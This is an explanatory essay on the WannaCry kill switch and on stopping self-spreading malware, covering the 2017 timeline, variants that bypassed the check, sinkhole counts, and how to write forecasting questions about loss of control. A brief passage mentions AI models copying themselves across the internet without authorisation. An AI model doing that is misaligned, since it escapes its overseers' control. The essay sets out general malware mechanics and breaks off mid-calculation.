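# Kill switches, outside intervention and whether control over spreading malware was lost

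## What stopping a worm means and why forecasters ask about it

WannaCry was a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person starting each copy. It began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017, encrypting the files on the machines it reached and demanding a ransom. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher unconnected to its makers, registered a web address that the worm's code checked, and the worm stopped spreading. Its makers never called it off, and for some hours nobody else knew how to, although anyone could have stopped it by registering the address. People who write forecasting questions about runaway software have to decide in advance whether such a case counts as a loss of control, and that takes some background on how worms work.

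### How a worm spreads

To spread, a worm finds a new machine, breaks in, copies itself across and runs. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms largely by how they carry out these steps.

The simplest way for a worm to find machines is scanning, which means trying network addresses in order or at random until a vulnerable machine answers. In 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 web servers this way in roughly 12 hours, possibly every vulnerable server it could reach. The taxonomy estimates that a better scanning routine could have cut this to two hours, and the fastest kind to under 15 minutes. Other worms, such as the Morris worm of 1988, instead take addresses from files on the machines they infect. These worms are harder for defenders to notice because each infected machine contacts only a few others that it already deals with.

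A worm breaks in through a flaw in software on the target machine, or through a weakness such as a stolen password. A patch is an update that closes the flaw. It keeps the worm from getting in that way, but it does not delete a copy already on the machine.

The third step, copying, strongly affects how an outbreak can be stopped. If every victim downloads the worm from one website, taking that website offline ends the spread, but there is no such website if infected machines send the worm directly to others. The last step, running, largely determines how fast the worm spreads. The fastest worms attack a service that is always switched on, so the new copy starts at once, while others don't start until a user opens a file or restarts the computer.

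The worms of 2026 take these steps differently. Many travel through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the loop: a programmer installs a poisoned package, a script in it searches the machine for publishing credentials, and the script uses them to put the worm into every other package they give access to. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on one such worm in August. The two billion is the number of times the affected packages are downloaded in an ordinary month, not the number of infected machines. Somebody does type the install command, but for their own reasons and without knowing about the worm. Weaver and colleagues used a similar definition, counting code as a worm when user action is not central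 to starting it.

A worm's payload is whatever it does on a machine besides spreading. WannaCry's payload encrypted files. By 2003, worms most commonly had no payload or one that did not work, but they still did harm through the traffic they generated. A bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm, while a worm with a bug in its payload can still spread. So a defender can disable either part and leave the other working.

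Some malware also depends on a command server, a computer that sends the operators' instructions to infected machines. The machines often find this server through a registered domain name. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, explains that many malware authors make their programs compute new domain names every day. Only the authors know the formula, so they can register the next name and regain control even after losing all their servers.

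Defenders can also register these domains. If a researcher registers the name first, infected machines connect to the researcher's server, called a sinkhole. Hutchins did this for a living and described his routine in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He looked for unregistered or expired domains that active malware was using, pointed them at a sinkhole, and used the incoming connections to map the infections and help warn victims. Then he studied the code for a weakness that would let the domain's holder take over the malware or prevent its spread. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. Most sinkholes are useful mainly for counting infections. WannaCry was unusual because the worm quit if it successfully connected to the domain.

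### Halting, removal and repair

Many disagreements about whether a worm outbreak was under control come from using the word "stopped" loosely. It can mean that the worm was halted, so there were no new infections, that it was removed from the machines it had already infected, or that the files and services its payload damaged were restored.

Suppose a worm has infected 1,000 machines by noon, and its payload encrypts each machine's files a few hours after arrival. At noon, with 600 machines already encrypted, network providers block the type of connection that the worm uses to break in. At midnight the number of infected machines is still 1,000, so halting has succeeded completely. But no copies have been removed and no machines have been repaired. The damage has also grown, because the block did not affect the copies already running, and the other 400 machines lost their files during the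 afternoon. A newspaper could truthfully report that evening both that the worm had been stopped and that the damage had grown.

Incident handlers have long made a similar separation. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), published by the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into containment, eradication and recovery. These stages closely match halting, removal and repair, but containment also includes preventing further damage to machines that are already infected, so in the invented outbreak it would be half done. The guide warns that disconnecting a machine can make matters worse, since some malware contacts another computer at intervals and overwrites the hard drive when the connection fails.

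A halt also lasts only as long as whatever caused it. If the providers in the example lift their block while the 1,000 copies are still running and other machines remain unpatched, the worm starts spreading again. Souppaya and Scarfone describe reinfections that go on for weeks or months. A copy can come back when somebody restores an old backup, or sit on removable media for years until somebody plugs it in. They advise against declaring an incident over until so few infected and vulnerable machines remain that, if all of them went online together and every vulnerable one caught the worm, the overall impact would be minimal.

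Something like this seems to have happened with Shai-Hulud, an npm worm. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the security company Aikido had found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new package releases after a gap of 111 days. The payload could have come from a surviving copy of the worm or from a person who published it again. Only a surviving copy would show that the earlier halt was incomplete, and the payload alone is not enough to tell which happened.

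### Who might stop a worm

Seven parties come up again and again. They differ in what they can do and, more importantly, in how far their actions reach.

| Party | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Build in a kill switch, a condition or signal that makes running copies stop, and set it off later | Works only in copies that contain it |
| Operator | Send a stop instruction from the command server | The worm must accept instructions, and the operator must still hold the server |
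| Machine owner | Patch the machine, disconnect it, delete the copy | Reaches only the owner's own machines |
| Network provider | Block the traffic by which the worm spreads | Blocks legitimate traffic as well, and misses copying inside a local network |
| Domain or software registry | Redirect a domain; delete an infected package and block the account that published it | Helps only against a worm that relies on that domain or registry |
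| Police | Seize servers and arrest operators | A worm that needs no operator carries on after the arrest |
| Independent researcher | Find a kill switch or a flaw in the code; run a sinkhole | The code must offer an opening, and the law must allow its use |

A worm's author and operator are often the same people, but not always. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that attackers with little skill can buy a toolkit and customise the malware it produces. Whoever made the Slapper worm added a new method of attack to the source code of an older worm, Scalper. In such cases, the person who released the worm may not understand it well enough to stop it, though someone who had no part in the release might.

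Everyone in the table below the operator is an outsider. Together, outsiders have a lot of power, but much of it is spread among people who can each do only a little. A machine owner who installs a patch stops the worm on one machine. Outbreaks do end that way, but only when enough owners act. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations not to rely on users if they can help it, because some never get the instructions and others follow them incorrectly. Drastic measures are also hard to sustain. A company might shut down email to contain a worm, but patching and cleaning every machine can take weeks, and few companies can do without email that long.

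A researcher who finds the right opening can act on thousands of other people's machines. Sometimes the payload provides that opening. Code Red II left a backdoor on infected machines that anyone with a web browser could use. The worm's author presumably didn't intend it as a way to stop the worm, but some outsiders set up sites that used the backdoor to switch off the vulnerable web server software and restart the machine.

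### Forecasting questions and events that people can observe

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, and forecasters answer with probabilities. After that date, someone resolves the question as yes or no so that the forecasts can be scored, following written rules called resolution criteria.

Vague criteria cause trouble even on everyday subjects. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how to settle the bet because its wording did not define "regularly" or "restaurant", and the dispute eventually went to an arbiter.

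The forecasting site Metaculus tries to prevent such disputes. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for defined terms, authoritative sources, plans for edge cases and little room for discretion. They also include a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: could a genuine clairvoyant, looking into the future, tell you definitively whether the criteria had come true? One of their examples of a question that struggles with this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The guidelines suggest replacing it with several specific questions that somebody can check.

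"Will humans lose control of an AI system?" has the same weakness, and policymakers want an answer. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced AI must report, and a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition that officials could act on, and they worry that this will lead to both false alarms and poor forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of catastrophic events, and cited experts whose estimate for a catastrophe related to AI was 0.3% by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. A slightly broader or narrower definition of the event could easily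 change such small probabilities severalfold.

Better forecasters will not fix this, because a forecaster of any skill answers the question as worded. That includes AI systems, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Forecasting questions about self-copying can be hard to resolve, even though self-copying happens on actual machines. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, asks how likely a model much larger than GPT-4 is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list marks this question as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. Part of the difficulty is specific to the question, which concerns a particular future model but doesn't specify what to assume about the safety work and regulation around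 it. But even if the copying were confirmed, forecasters still wouldn't know whether anyone could stop the copies, so they couldn't say whether control had been lost.

Whether a worm can be stopped is hard to observe. Sinkholes can give a rough count of infected machines, but nobody can see that a worm is stoppable until somebody stops it, or at least reads the code and works out how. At ten in the morning on 12 May 2017, an observer with a perfect list of WannaCry's victims would not have known that registering one domain name would end the outbreak. Even Tetlock's clairvoyant, who sees everything that happens up to 2030, could not tell whether a measure that nobody tried would have worked. This is the main reason to write such questions around an event, such as a number of infected machines, or a number of days of further spread after a named agency has tried to end it. The drawback is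 that the event may not show whether the worm can be stopped. A worm can pass any such threshold while an undiscovered kill switch sits in its code, and a small worm that nobody can stop may never reach it.

Two tests for lost control differ on who must be unable to stop the software. Under the creator test, control is lost when the people who released it can no longer stop it, while under the anyone test, it is lost only when nobody can. WannaCry is an awkward case for both, since its makers could have registered the kill-switch address just as easily as Hutchins did.

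## WannaCry's domain check and the researcher who set it off

The self-copying part of WannaCry was a single Windows program, and the same unaltered file went to every victim. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, and Lee, Mercer and colleagues, who examined the worm for the network company Cisco during the outbreak, describe what the program did on each new machine:

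1. A machine that already has the worm breaks into another through a flaw in Windows file sharing, copies the program across and starts it.
2. The program requests a web page from one fixed address, a string of 41 characters followed by ".com". Most of the characters come from the upper two rows of letters on a keyboard, and Lee and colleagues thought the string looked almost as if a person had typed it.
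3. If a web server answers, the program exits. At this point it has not encrypted anything or looked for other machines.
4. If the request fails, the program installs itself as a service, which Windows starts again at every boot. It scans the local network and random internet addresses for more machines to infect, and it unpacks the payload that encrypts files.

The program checks only whether the connection succeeded, so any response counts as success in step 3, and any kind of failure in step 4 means the malware runs. The request fails if nobody has registered the address, as was the case when the outbreak began. It also fails if the address is registered but has no web server, if a firewall blocks the request, or if the machine can reach its neighbours but not the internet.

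Blocking a suspicious address is normally a sensible response to malware, but blocking the one WannaCry checked let the worm run. Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, written for the security training organisation SANS, told administrators not to block the address and to make sure that their machines could reach it without a proxy, an intermediate server through which many companies route web traffic. A reader, Erik van Straten, replied that his internet provider had cut him off that weekend after he opened a web page that linked to the address and his browser looked it up in the background. The provider would have cut off an infected machine too, and the worm on it would have kept running.

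Ullrich also suggested that companies whose networks could not reach the address set up an internal web server and redirect the address to it. An administrator could then use the kill switch for one company without owning the domain. According to Ullrich, the program also refuses to run on a computer if it finds a certain entry in that computer's Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and the company Rendition Infosec released a tool that writes this entry.

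The program makes its request only when it starts, so copies already running when the address began responding did not stop at that moment. Kryptos Logic, which employed Hutchins, reports in *WannaCry* (2017) that a copy scans for 24 hours and then stops until Windows next restarts, when it makes the request again.

Suppose the worm infects machine A at 14:00, fails to reach the domain, and starts scanning. The domain begins to answer at 15:00, but this doesn't affect the copy already running on A. At 16:00 A breaks into a vulnerable machine, B, where the new copy gets an answer from the domain and exits. A can break into B repeatedly with the same result. The copy on A stops scanning when somebody restarts the machine, or after 24 hours, but A's files stay encrypted. Machines infected after 15:00 don't spread the worm if they can reach the domain.

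### The timeline of 12 May 2017

The times below are in UTC, an hour behind British summer time. The two earliest come from Lee and colleagues, who used records from a Cisco address-lookup service and from decoy machines that attract attackers. The rest come from the post Hutchins published the next day as MalwareTech and from TechCrunch, which reconstructed the episode in 2019 with the researchers, using their chat messages.

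| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:24 | Cisco's service receives the first lookups of the address |
| Shortly before 09:00 | Scanning of Cisco's decoy machines starts to rise |
| About 09:00 | Hutchins, on a week off, checks a British threat-sharing site, sees nothing significant and later goes out to lunch |
| About 13:30 | He comes home to a flood of reports from the National Health Service (NHS) and obtains a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher |
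| Probably 15:03 | He registers the address |
| 17:23 | He asks a colleague to check whether the worm will switch to other addresses |
| About 17:30 | The colleague's first reading of the code is that the registration set off the encryption |
| Between 18:15 and 18:30 | The researchers work out that the registration stopped it |

Hutchins gave no time for the registration. Histories of the outbreak usually put it at 15:03, which fits his account. He needed some time after 13:30 to get hold of the worm and run it, and by 17:23 he had stabilised his overloaded servers and published a live map of infections. WhoAPI's *What is the domain name that stopped WannaCry?* looked up the registration record, which confirms the date and shows that the domain pointed to a sinkhole. The registrar's own log would be the best source for the exact minute.

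Even then, 15:03 would be slightly too early as the time of the stop, because a new registration takes a while to spread through the internet's address system. While Hutchins waited, he ran the worm again on an isolated test machine, and it encrypted the dummy files he had left there. It then started contacting random addresses through the channel that Windows uses for file sharing, and he began to suspect that it spread by itself. Seconds after the address went live, an analyst from Cisco asked him for his copy and found that it did nothing, which neither of them could explain.

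For more than two hours, the kill switch was on and nobody involved seems to have known it. Hutchins had registered the domain to count victims, as he did with other malware domains. He was busy keeping the sinkhole running, partly because a large botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that he had sinkholed the week before was using up the bandwidth. Kryptos Logic objects to the popular story of an accidental hero because he registered the domain deliberately and only its effect was a surprise.

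TechCrunch reported that after the false alarm at 17:30, the researchers went back and forth over the code, unsure whether to keep the domain up. If they had taken it down as a precaution, every new copy would have started encrypting and spreading again. The colleague, Jamie Hankins, later said that the relevant code was simple but still took them 45 minutes to understand, with the news from the hospitals playing in the background.

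Hutchins's contact pointed him to a message by Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, who had found that the worm no longer ran now that somebody had sinkholed the domain. Hutchins then tested this. He ran the worm on his test machine and nothing happened. He changed a setting so that the address would not connect, ran the same file again, and it encrypted the machine. Only the connection differed between the two runs, so the connection had stopped the worm. The result applied to other people's machines because they had all received the same file. Hutchins still read the code to make sure.

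Mackenzie, writing for Sophos, credits Hutchins and Hankins jointly with registering the domain. Hutchins, TechCrunch and Kryptos Logic all say that Hutchins registered it himself. Hankins came in that evening to read the code and did much of the work to keep the domain online over the following days, which may be why Mackenzie credits them both.

### Why the authors put the check there

WannaCry's authors have never explained the domain check. One theory is that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control, which they could do by registering the address.

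The other theory is that WannaCry's developers were trying to detect sandboxes, the isolated machines on which analysts run malware to study it. Many sandboxes answer every web request themselves so that the malware behaves as if it were online. An unregistered address should never answer, so if one does, the program is probably in a sandbox, and exiting hides its behaviour from the analyst. Hutchins came to favour this theory within a day and cited the precedent of Necurs, an older piece of malware that looks up five random addresses and exits if all of them lead to the same place. WannaCry relied on one fixed address, so when Hutchins registered it, every new copy exited as though it were in a sandbox. Mackenzie also considers this explanation more likely, and Kryptos Logic presumed it.

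Grooten found neither theory satisfying. Researchers register unclaimed malware domains so routinely that WannaCry's authors must have expected somebody to take this one quickly. The domain was a poor kill switch because any stranger could trigger it, and a poor sandbox detector because registering it would set the detector off everywhere. Necurs had a better sandbox detector, and an author who wanted a private kill switch could, for example, have made the worm obey only a message signed with a secret key.

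This objection is strong only if WannaCry's creators were careful, and there is evidence that they were in a hurry. Most of that evidence comes from the criminal complaint in which the US Department of Justice charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks. The FBI agent Nathan Shields swore the complaint on 8 June 2018, and it became public that September, according to TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in WannaCry, Sony attacks*. Shields attributes the May worm and two earlier versions of WannaCry to the same people. The earlier versions could not spread across the internet by themselves, but the May version could. The defence company BAE Systems concluded that the May version probably reused attack code that the security firm RiskSense had published on 9 May. If so, WannaCry's creators had at most three days to build that code into their worm.

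Other parts of WannaCry also look unfinished. Shields notes that it could not automatically match a ransom payment to the victim who had made it, so paying unlocked nothing unless the victim contacted the attackers. People who released ransomware in that state could easily have overlooked what would happen when somebody registered their test address.

The complaint also gives the sandbox theory some indirect support. Between the February version and the next one, WannaCry's developers moved the encryption code into a separate, scrambled module that was harder for antivirus software to examine, so they had already put work into avoiding analysis. The position of the domain check fits both theories. It sits at the start of the program that spreads the malware, where a kill switch would go, but a sandbox detector would also have to run before any incriminating code.

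In the part of the complaint about WannaCry, Shields mentions "a lengthy domain embedded in the code" only as a way of finding victims, since a computer in California that tried to look it up had almost certainly caught the worm. He doesn't say why the worm's creators included it. The best guess seems to be that they were rushing to build a sandbox detector. Whatever they intended, the check is a kill switch because it makes copies of the worm stop.

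In August 2017, after US authorities arrested Hutchins over malware unrelated to WannaCry that he had written as a teenager, a rumour also spread that he had planted the check himself so that he could be the one to find it. Grooten, who knew him, thought this no more likely than that Grooten or the reader had written the worm. The best argument against the rumour is that finding the address took hardly any skill. scrapbird showed in *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch* that the address appears in a list of the file's readable text, in an automatic report of the program's network traffic, and in the code at the program's starting point. scrapbird used a slightly later version of the worm by mistake, but the address is in the same place in the original.

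### Before and after the registration

Before 15:03, using the kill switch was cheap and took little skill. Hutchins paid £8.50 for the domain, according to TechCentral. A buyer needed a copy of the worm, or the address from somebody who had one, and a server that would answer requests. As Hutchins showed, the buyer did not need to understand the code.

For more than seven and a half hours after the first lookups, WannaCry's creators could have registered the domain themselves. The worm therefore had a recall mechanism, meaning a kill switch that its creators could use to stop copies they had already released, although anyone else could use it too. If they meant the check as a brake, they chose to let the worm run while hospitals turned patients away, but if they meant it to detect sandboxes, they may not have realised that they could stop the worm. The mechanism was available to them in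 both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the code alone whether they knew they could stop it.

Someone with worse intentions than Hutchins could also have registered the domain. By controlling whether the server answered, they could have paused the worm and let it run again.

After the domain was registered, its server had to stay online. The worm was still breaking into unpatched machines, like machine B in the example, and each new copy exited only because the server answered. If the server had gone down, the next copy to reach B would have run in full. Kryptos Logic thought an outage in the first 48 hours could plausibly have let the worm start spreading around the world again.

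The first attack came at about 07:00 UTC on 13 May, the morning after the registration. Mirai, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of hijacked internet-connected devices, flooded the domain with junk traffic. The attackers may have had no interest in WannaCry. Hankins told TechCrunch that he and Hutchins had been tracking Mirai in public and that its operators "weren't fans of us". The researchers were renting servers from Amazon, and more were added automatically to absorb the traffic, so the domain stayed up. Kryptos Logic describes further floods over the following days.

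The domain faced other threats besides the floods. French police seized two of the researchers' servers from a data centre, apparently because they believed the domain was helping WannaCry to spread. WhoAPI found a message reporting that somebody had tried to hijack the domain registration. A successful hijack would have let the hijacker turn the worm back on. Cloudflare, the internet company that later took over the hosting, told TechCrunch in 2019 that it still received a handful of requests a year to take the domain down, from people who had also mistaken it for part of the attack.

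Hutchins was reluctant to hand the domain over to Cloudflare because he feared it would be harder to identify and warn organisations that had the worm without knowing it. But he and Hankins were exhausted. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days and told TechCrunch that every alert made him fear the domain had gone offline. They moved it to Cloudflare late on 15 May UTC. TechCrunch reported in July 2019 that the domain had not gone down once and that copies of WannaCry were still contacting it. Hankins, by then head of security at Kryptos Logic, still controlled it. The kill switch therefore relied on Kryptos Logic keeping the domain, Cloudflare keeping the server up, and each victim's own network letting the request through.

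### Later versions, with other addresses or no check

Hutchins warned in his post of 13 May that his sinkhole stopped only the version he had examined, and that someone could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared the next day.

Security researcher Matthieu Suiche described two new versions of the worm in *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017). A colleague had caught the first one spreading on real machines. It was the original worm with two letters of the address changed. Suiche says he found the new address in less than a minute. He registered it at once and pointed it at the sinkhole that Hutchins and Hankins were running. By the time he updated his post, this had stopped the new version on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a third address, which the company's team had registered and which was receiving about one connection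 a second.

Kryptos Logic was baffled that anyone would release a new version with a kill switch in it. Its best explanation was that somebody with basic skills had edited the finished program to put in a new address, and it thought this person must have meant researchers to find it. An editor who wanted damage or money could just as easily have removed the check. Kryptos Logic also says that these versions hardly spread. That is hard to reconcile with Suiche's figure of 10,000 machines, though 10,000 is few compared with the roughly 727,000 internet addresses that Kryptos Logic counted as likely victims at the original domain in about two weeks.

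The other version that Suiche examined on 14 May had no working check. Somebody had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning, and the security company Kaspersky had not seen it on any of its customers' machines. The instruction to exit was still in the file, but the program skipped it. Because of this and the unchanged spacing of the data in the file, Suiche concluded that somebody had altered the finished program without access to the original source code. This version could still spread, but its payload was broken because the compressed archive holding the encryption software was corrupt.

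Over the next two years, worms of this kind almost completely replaced the original, at least among the attacks Sophos could see. Mackenzie counted 5.1 million attempts to infect Sophos customers in the last three months of 2018, involving 12,481 different files. The original WannaCry file accounted for only 40 of them, which could have been tests. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which covered nearly 98% of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the check. About half had the address deleted or altered. The rest ignored the result of the request or skipped the code that handled it. The changes appeared to come from a hex editor, a tool for changing individual bytes in a finished file, so Mackenzie doubted that the original authors had made them.

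Hutchins's domain could not stop these edited copies, and WannaCry's creators had no special power over them either. Some may still have had a kill switch, though. Copies with an altered address still made the request and ran because no server answered. Anyone who could register the altered address and put a server behind it should have been able to stop them, as Hutchins had stopped the original.

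The edited copies couldn't encrypt files, because the archive was corrupt in all 2,725. The most common file, responsible for 29% of the attempts, was the one that Suiche had examined on 14 May 2017. Mackenzie thinks it succeeded because a worm spreads more effectively without a kill switch, and because nobody has a reason to look for a worm that does no visible damage. It also gave its hosts some protection, since the original WannaCry skips machines that already have a copy. Suiche had thought the corrupt archive was a mistake that the attackers would soon correct, but it was still corrupt in the copies that Mackenzie collected a year and a half later.

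## How to tell whether a stop worked

Hutchins's domain stopped the original WannaCry wherever the worm could reach it, while edited copies went on spreading for years. Judging how well a stop like this worked requires estimates of how many copies it stopped and how many kept running, and some idea of what would have happened without it. Most published figures about WannaCry come from the sinkhole and mainly help estimate the number of copies stopped.

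### What a sinkhole counts

A sinkhole logs connections, often called hits. The original worm contacted the domain each time its program started, so a hit could mean that the worm had just broken into a machine or that a machine infected before the registration had restarted. Somebody could also have opened the address in a browser. The domain saved files only in the case of a new break-in, because the payload had probably already encrypted the files on a restarted machine, and a browser visit has nothing to do with the worm.

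Browser visits inflated the infection count in the first days. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) explains that news sites and social media carried links to the domain, and that the public graph of infections counted the clicks of thousands of people who followed them. Without browser visits, the total on the morning of 19 May was 416,989 connections. About a week later, Kryptos Logic estimated that the domain had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. These totals are too far apart to be counts of the same thing. The note's figure is labelled as connections, but it looks more like a count of separate internet addresses, since Kryptos Logic had counted about 727,000 addresses after two weeks.

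Counting internet addresses can understate or overstate the number of infected machines. A company often connects all its computers to the internet through one public address, which can hide thousands of machines. An internet provider may also keep giving the same machine new addresses, which makes it look like several victims if it restarts in between.

Kryptos Logic estimated the number of machines from the number of hits by assuming that a Windows machine restarts one to three times a day. On that assumption, an address that sends 300 hits in a day has 100 to 300 machines behind it. But a running copy of the worm on one of those machines can break into the same unpatched neighbour repeatedly, adding a hit each time. Kryptos Logic thought that most hits in late May came from break-ins, many of them repeats. One organisation had its first infection on 18 May and nearly 150,000 hits by 25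 May. Kryptos Logic guessed that this meant at least 15,000 machines and in theory up to 150,000.

The company's chief executive gave the US Congress a more extreme example, a hospital on the US east coast that had about 275,000 attempted infections in two days in June (Neino, 2017, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*). Hardly any hospital has that many computers, so most of the attempts must have been repeats.

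The biggest gap in the data for judging a stop is that a sinkhole logs only the machines that reach it. When a firewall blocks the domain, the worm runs and the sinkhole receives nothing. A rise in hits can therefore be good news, because it may mean that a company has unblocked the domain and the worm has started to exit on its machines. Kryptos Logic lists firewall changes among the causes of the rising count in 2017, and gives the example of a burst of 6 million hits in two days from one American cloud provider.

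### The share of machines on which the check fails

An outbreak can grow if each infected machine infects more than one other on average, and it dies out if the average is below one. This average is called the reproduction number. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) derives it for worms the way epidemiologists do for diseases.

Suppose that without a stop each running copy would infect R other machines. Somebody then turns on a kill switch, but the malware's check for it fails on a share q of machines. Each running copy still breaks into R machines. The new copy runs and spreads on R × q of them and exits on the rest. The new reproduction number is therefore R × q, and the kill switch ends the outbreak only if q is smaller than 1/R.

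The table shows three rounds of infection by an invented worm with R = 10 and 1,000 running copies, first with a check that fails on 5% of machines (R × q = 0.5) and then with one that fails on 20% (R × q = 2).

| Round | New running copies, q = 0.05 | Sinkhole hits, q = 0.05 | New running copies, q = 0.2 | Sinkhole hits, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9,500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 4,750 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
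| 3 | 125 | 2,375 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

With q = 0.05, the worm infects about 1,000 more machines in total and dies out. With q = 0.2, the kill switch works on four machines out of five, but the outbreak still doubles every round. The sinkhole's total after one round doesn't distinguish the two cases, and is even slightly higher when the worm dies out. Whether hits rise or fall from round to round does distinguish them, provided that firewall changes and repeat break-ins don't obscure the trend.

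R also changes during an outbreak. Chernikova and colleagues multiply it by the share of machines that are still vulnerable. If owners patch three quarters of the vulnerable machines, R falls from 10 to 2.5, and with q = 0.2 the reproduction number is 0.5. The outbreak would then end, though the kill switch alone could not have ended it. So before crediting a kill switch, an observer should check whether new infections fell faster than patching can explain. For WannaCry this is fairly easy to answer, because the original version's spread collapsed on the day its kill-switch domain was registered, and owners could not have patched hundreds of thousands of machines that quickly.

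Nobody seems to have measured q for WannaCry across the internet. An administrator can measure it for one company by requesting the address from a sample of machines. These requests have to bypass any proxy, as the worm's does, because an ordinary browser could reach the address from a machine where the worm's request would fail.

A quiet spell is weaker evidence that an outbreak has stopped than it seems. Chernikova and colleagues used records of 15 WannaCry outbreaks in a closed network of 51 virtual machines. The researchers who ran the worm had blocked all outside traffic, so no copy could have reached the kill-switch domain. Infected machines often paused and then resumed their attacks, and a model with a dormant stage fitted 14 of the 15 runs better than the standard epidemic models. In that model, the pauses slow an outbreak but don't change its reproduction number, so an outbreak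 that would have grown without them still grows.

### Failures that cluster inside one company

The formula R × q assumes even mixing, meaning an infected machine is equally likely to reach any other. Chernikova and colleagues consider this reasonable inside a single local network, where every machine can scan every other. The assumption fits larger networks badly, because a few hubs have many connections and most machines have few. For those networks, they derive a threshold that depends on the map of connections as well as the infection and recovery rates. The denser the connections, the more easily a worm keeps spreading.

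Machines on which a kill switch fails are likely to be densely connected, since they often sit behind the same firewall. In a hypothetical outbreak across 100 companies with 1,000 vulnerable machines each, every running copy breaks into nine machines in its own company and one elsewhere. If the kill switch fails on 5% of the machines in every company, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

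Suppose that the check fails on every machine in five of the companies and on none in the other 95. The overall q is still 5%, but the average of 0.5 doesn't describe either group. Inside the five companies, each running copy produces nine more, so once the worm gets into one of them it infects nearly all 1,000 machines. In the other 95 companies it cannot spread at all.

How far the worm spreads depends on why the check fails. If the five companies have no internet connection, the worm stays in whichever company somebody brought it into. If their firewalls block only the domain, 1,000 infected machines in one company will make about 1,000 break-ins elsewhere. About 40 of those will be in the other four companies, which will soon lose their machines too. Either way, the stop protects at least 95,000 of the 100,000 machines, though an employee of one of the five companies would reasonably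 say that it didn't work.

### WannaCry after the registration

The chipmaker TSMC was in the position of those five companies. On the evening of 3 August 2018, almost 15 months after Hutchins registered the domain, a virus began to spread through its factories in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) traced it to a mistake in installing a new tool, which spread the virus once staff connected it to the company network. In its annual report, TSMC added that the equipment had arrived infected and that firewall controls had not stopped the virus from spreading. According to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*, the company identified the virus as a variant of WannaCry that had stopped production for two days. TSMC expected the outbreak to cut its third-quarter revenue by about 3%.

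These accounts don't explain why the kill switch gave no protection. The factory network may have had no route to the domain, or the variant may have lacked a working check, like nearly all the copies that Sophos was blocking by the end of that year. TSMC said that its data remained intact, which suggests an edited copy with the broken payload, though that is only a guess. Such a copy could still have stopped machines. In Kryptos Logic's tests on Windows XP computers, the original worm failed to infect them but crashed some of them.

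Copies that were already running when the domain went live should all have stopped by the afternoon of 13 May, because of the 24-hour limit on scanning. Any copy still scanning after that was either an edited version or one that had failed to reach the domain when it last started.

Some copies evidently kept scanning, because the hits kept coming. Neino reported 60 million attempted infections in the first month, and by December 2017 Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million. The same organisations turned up month after month, including at least 250 companies worth over $1 billion that had each sent more than 1,000 hits. Kryptos Logic thought a few infected machines could keep the worm going indefinitely in a vulnerable network. One reason is that companies set up new machines from old copies of Windows that lack the patch, and the worm can infect them before they are updated.

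By 2019 the sinkhole figures had become hard to interpret. Hankins, who controlled the domain, said it had prevented about 60 million ransomware detonations in June of that year. Mackenzie takes this to mean that thousands of machines may still have had the original worm, and that only the domain was preventing a second outbreak. But the original file had accounted for almost none of the attempts that Sophos blocked in late 2018. If the original was still breaking into machines about 60 million times a month, Sophos should have seen it far more often.

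Many edited copies may still contact the domain, which would account for some of the 60 million. About half of the files that Mackenzie examined still had the address, and these appear to send the original request and then keep running whatever the response. The sinkhole would count each request as a prevented infection, even though the copy kept spreading and had no working payload. Restarts of old infections probably account for some of the total as well.

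Counting the copies that still run takes a different method, and Armis' *WannaCry Two Years Later* (2019) describes one. Armis, a security company, set up five decoy machines that imitated vulnerable Windows computers. In just under a week they received more than 1,500 successful attacks from separate addresses. Armis then worked back to the number of attackers:

1. An infected machine runs 32 scanning threads that each try a random internet address every 1.5 seconds, which makes 76,800 addresses an hour.
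2. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so in any hour an infected machine has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of trying a particular decoy.
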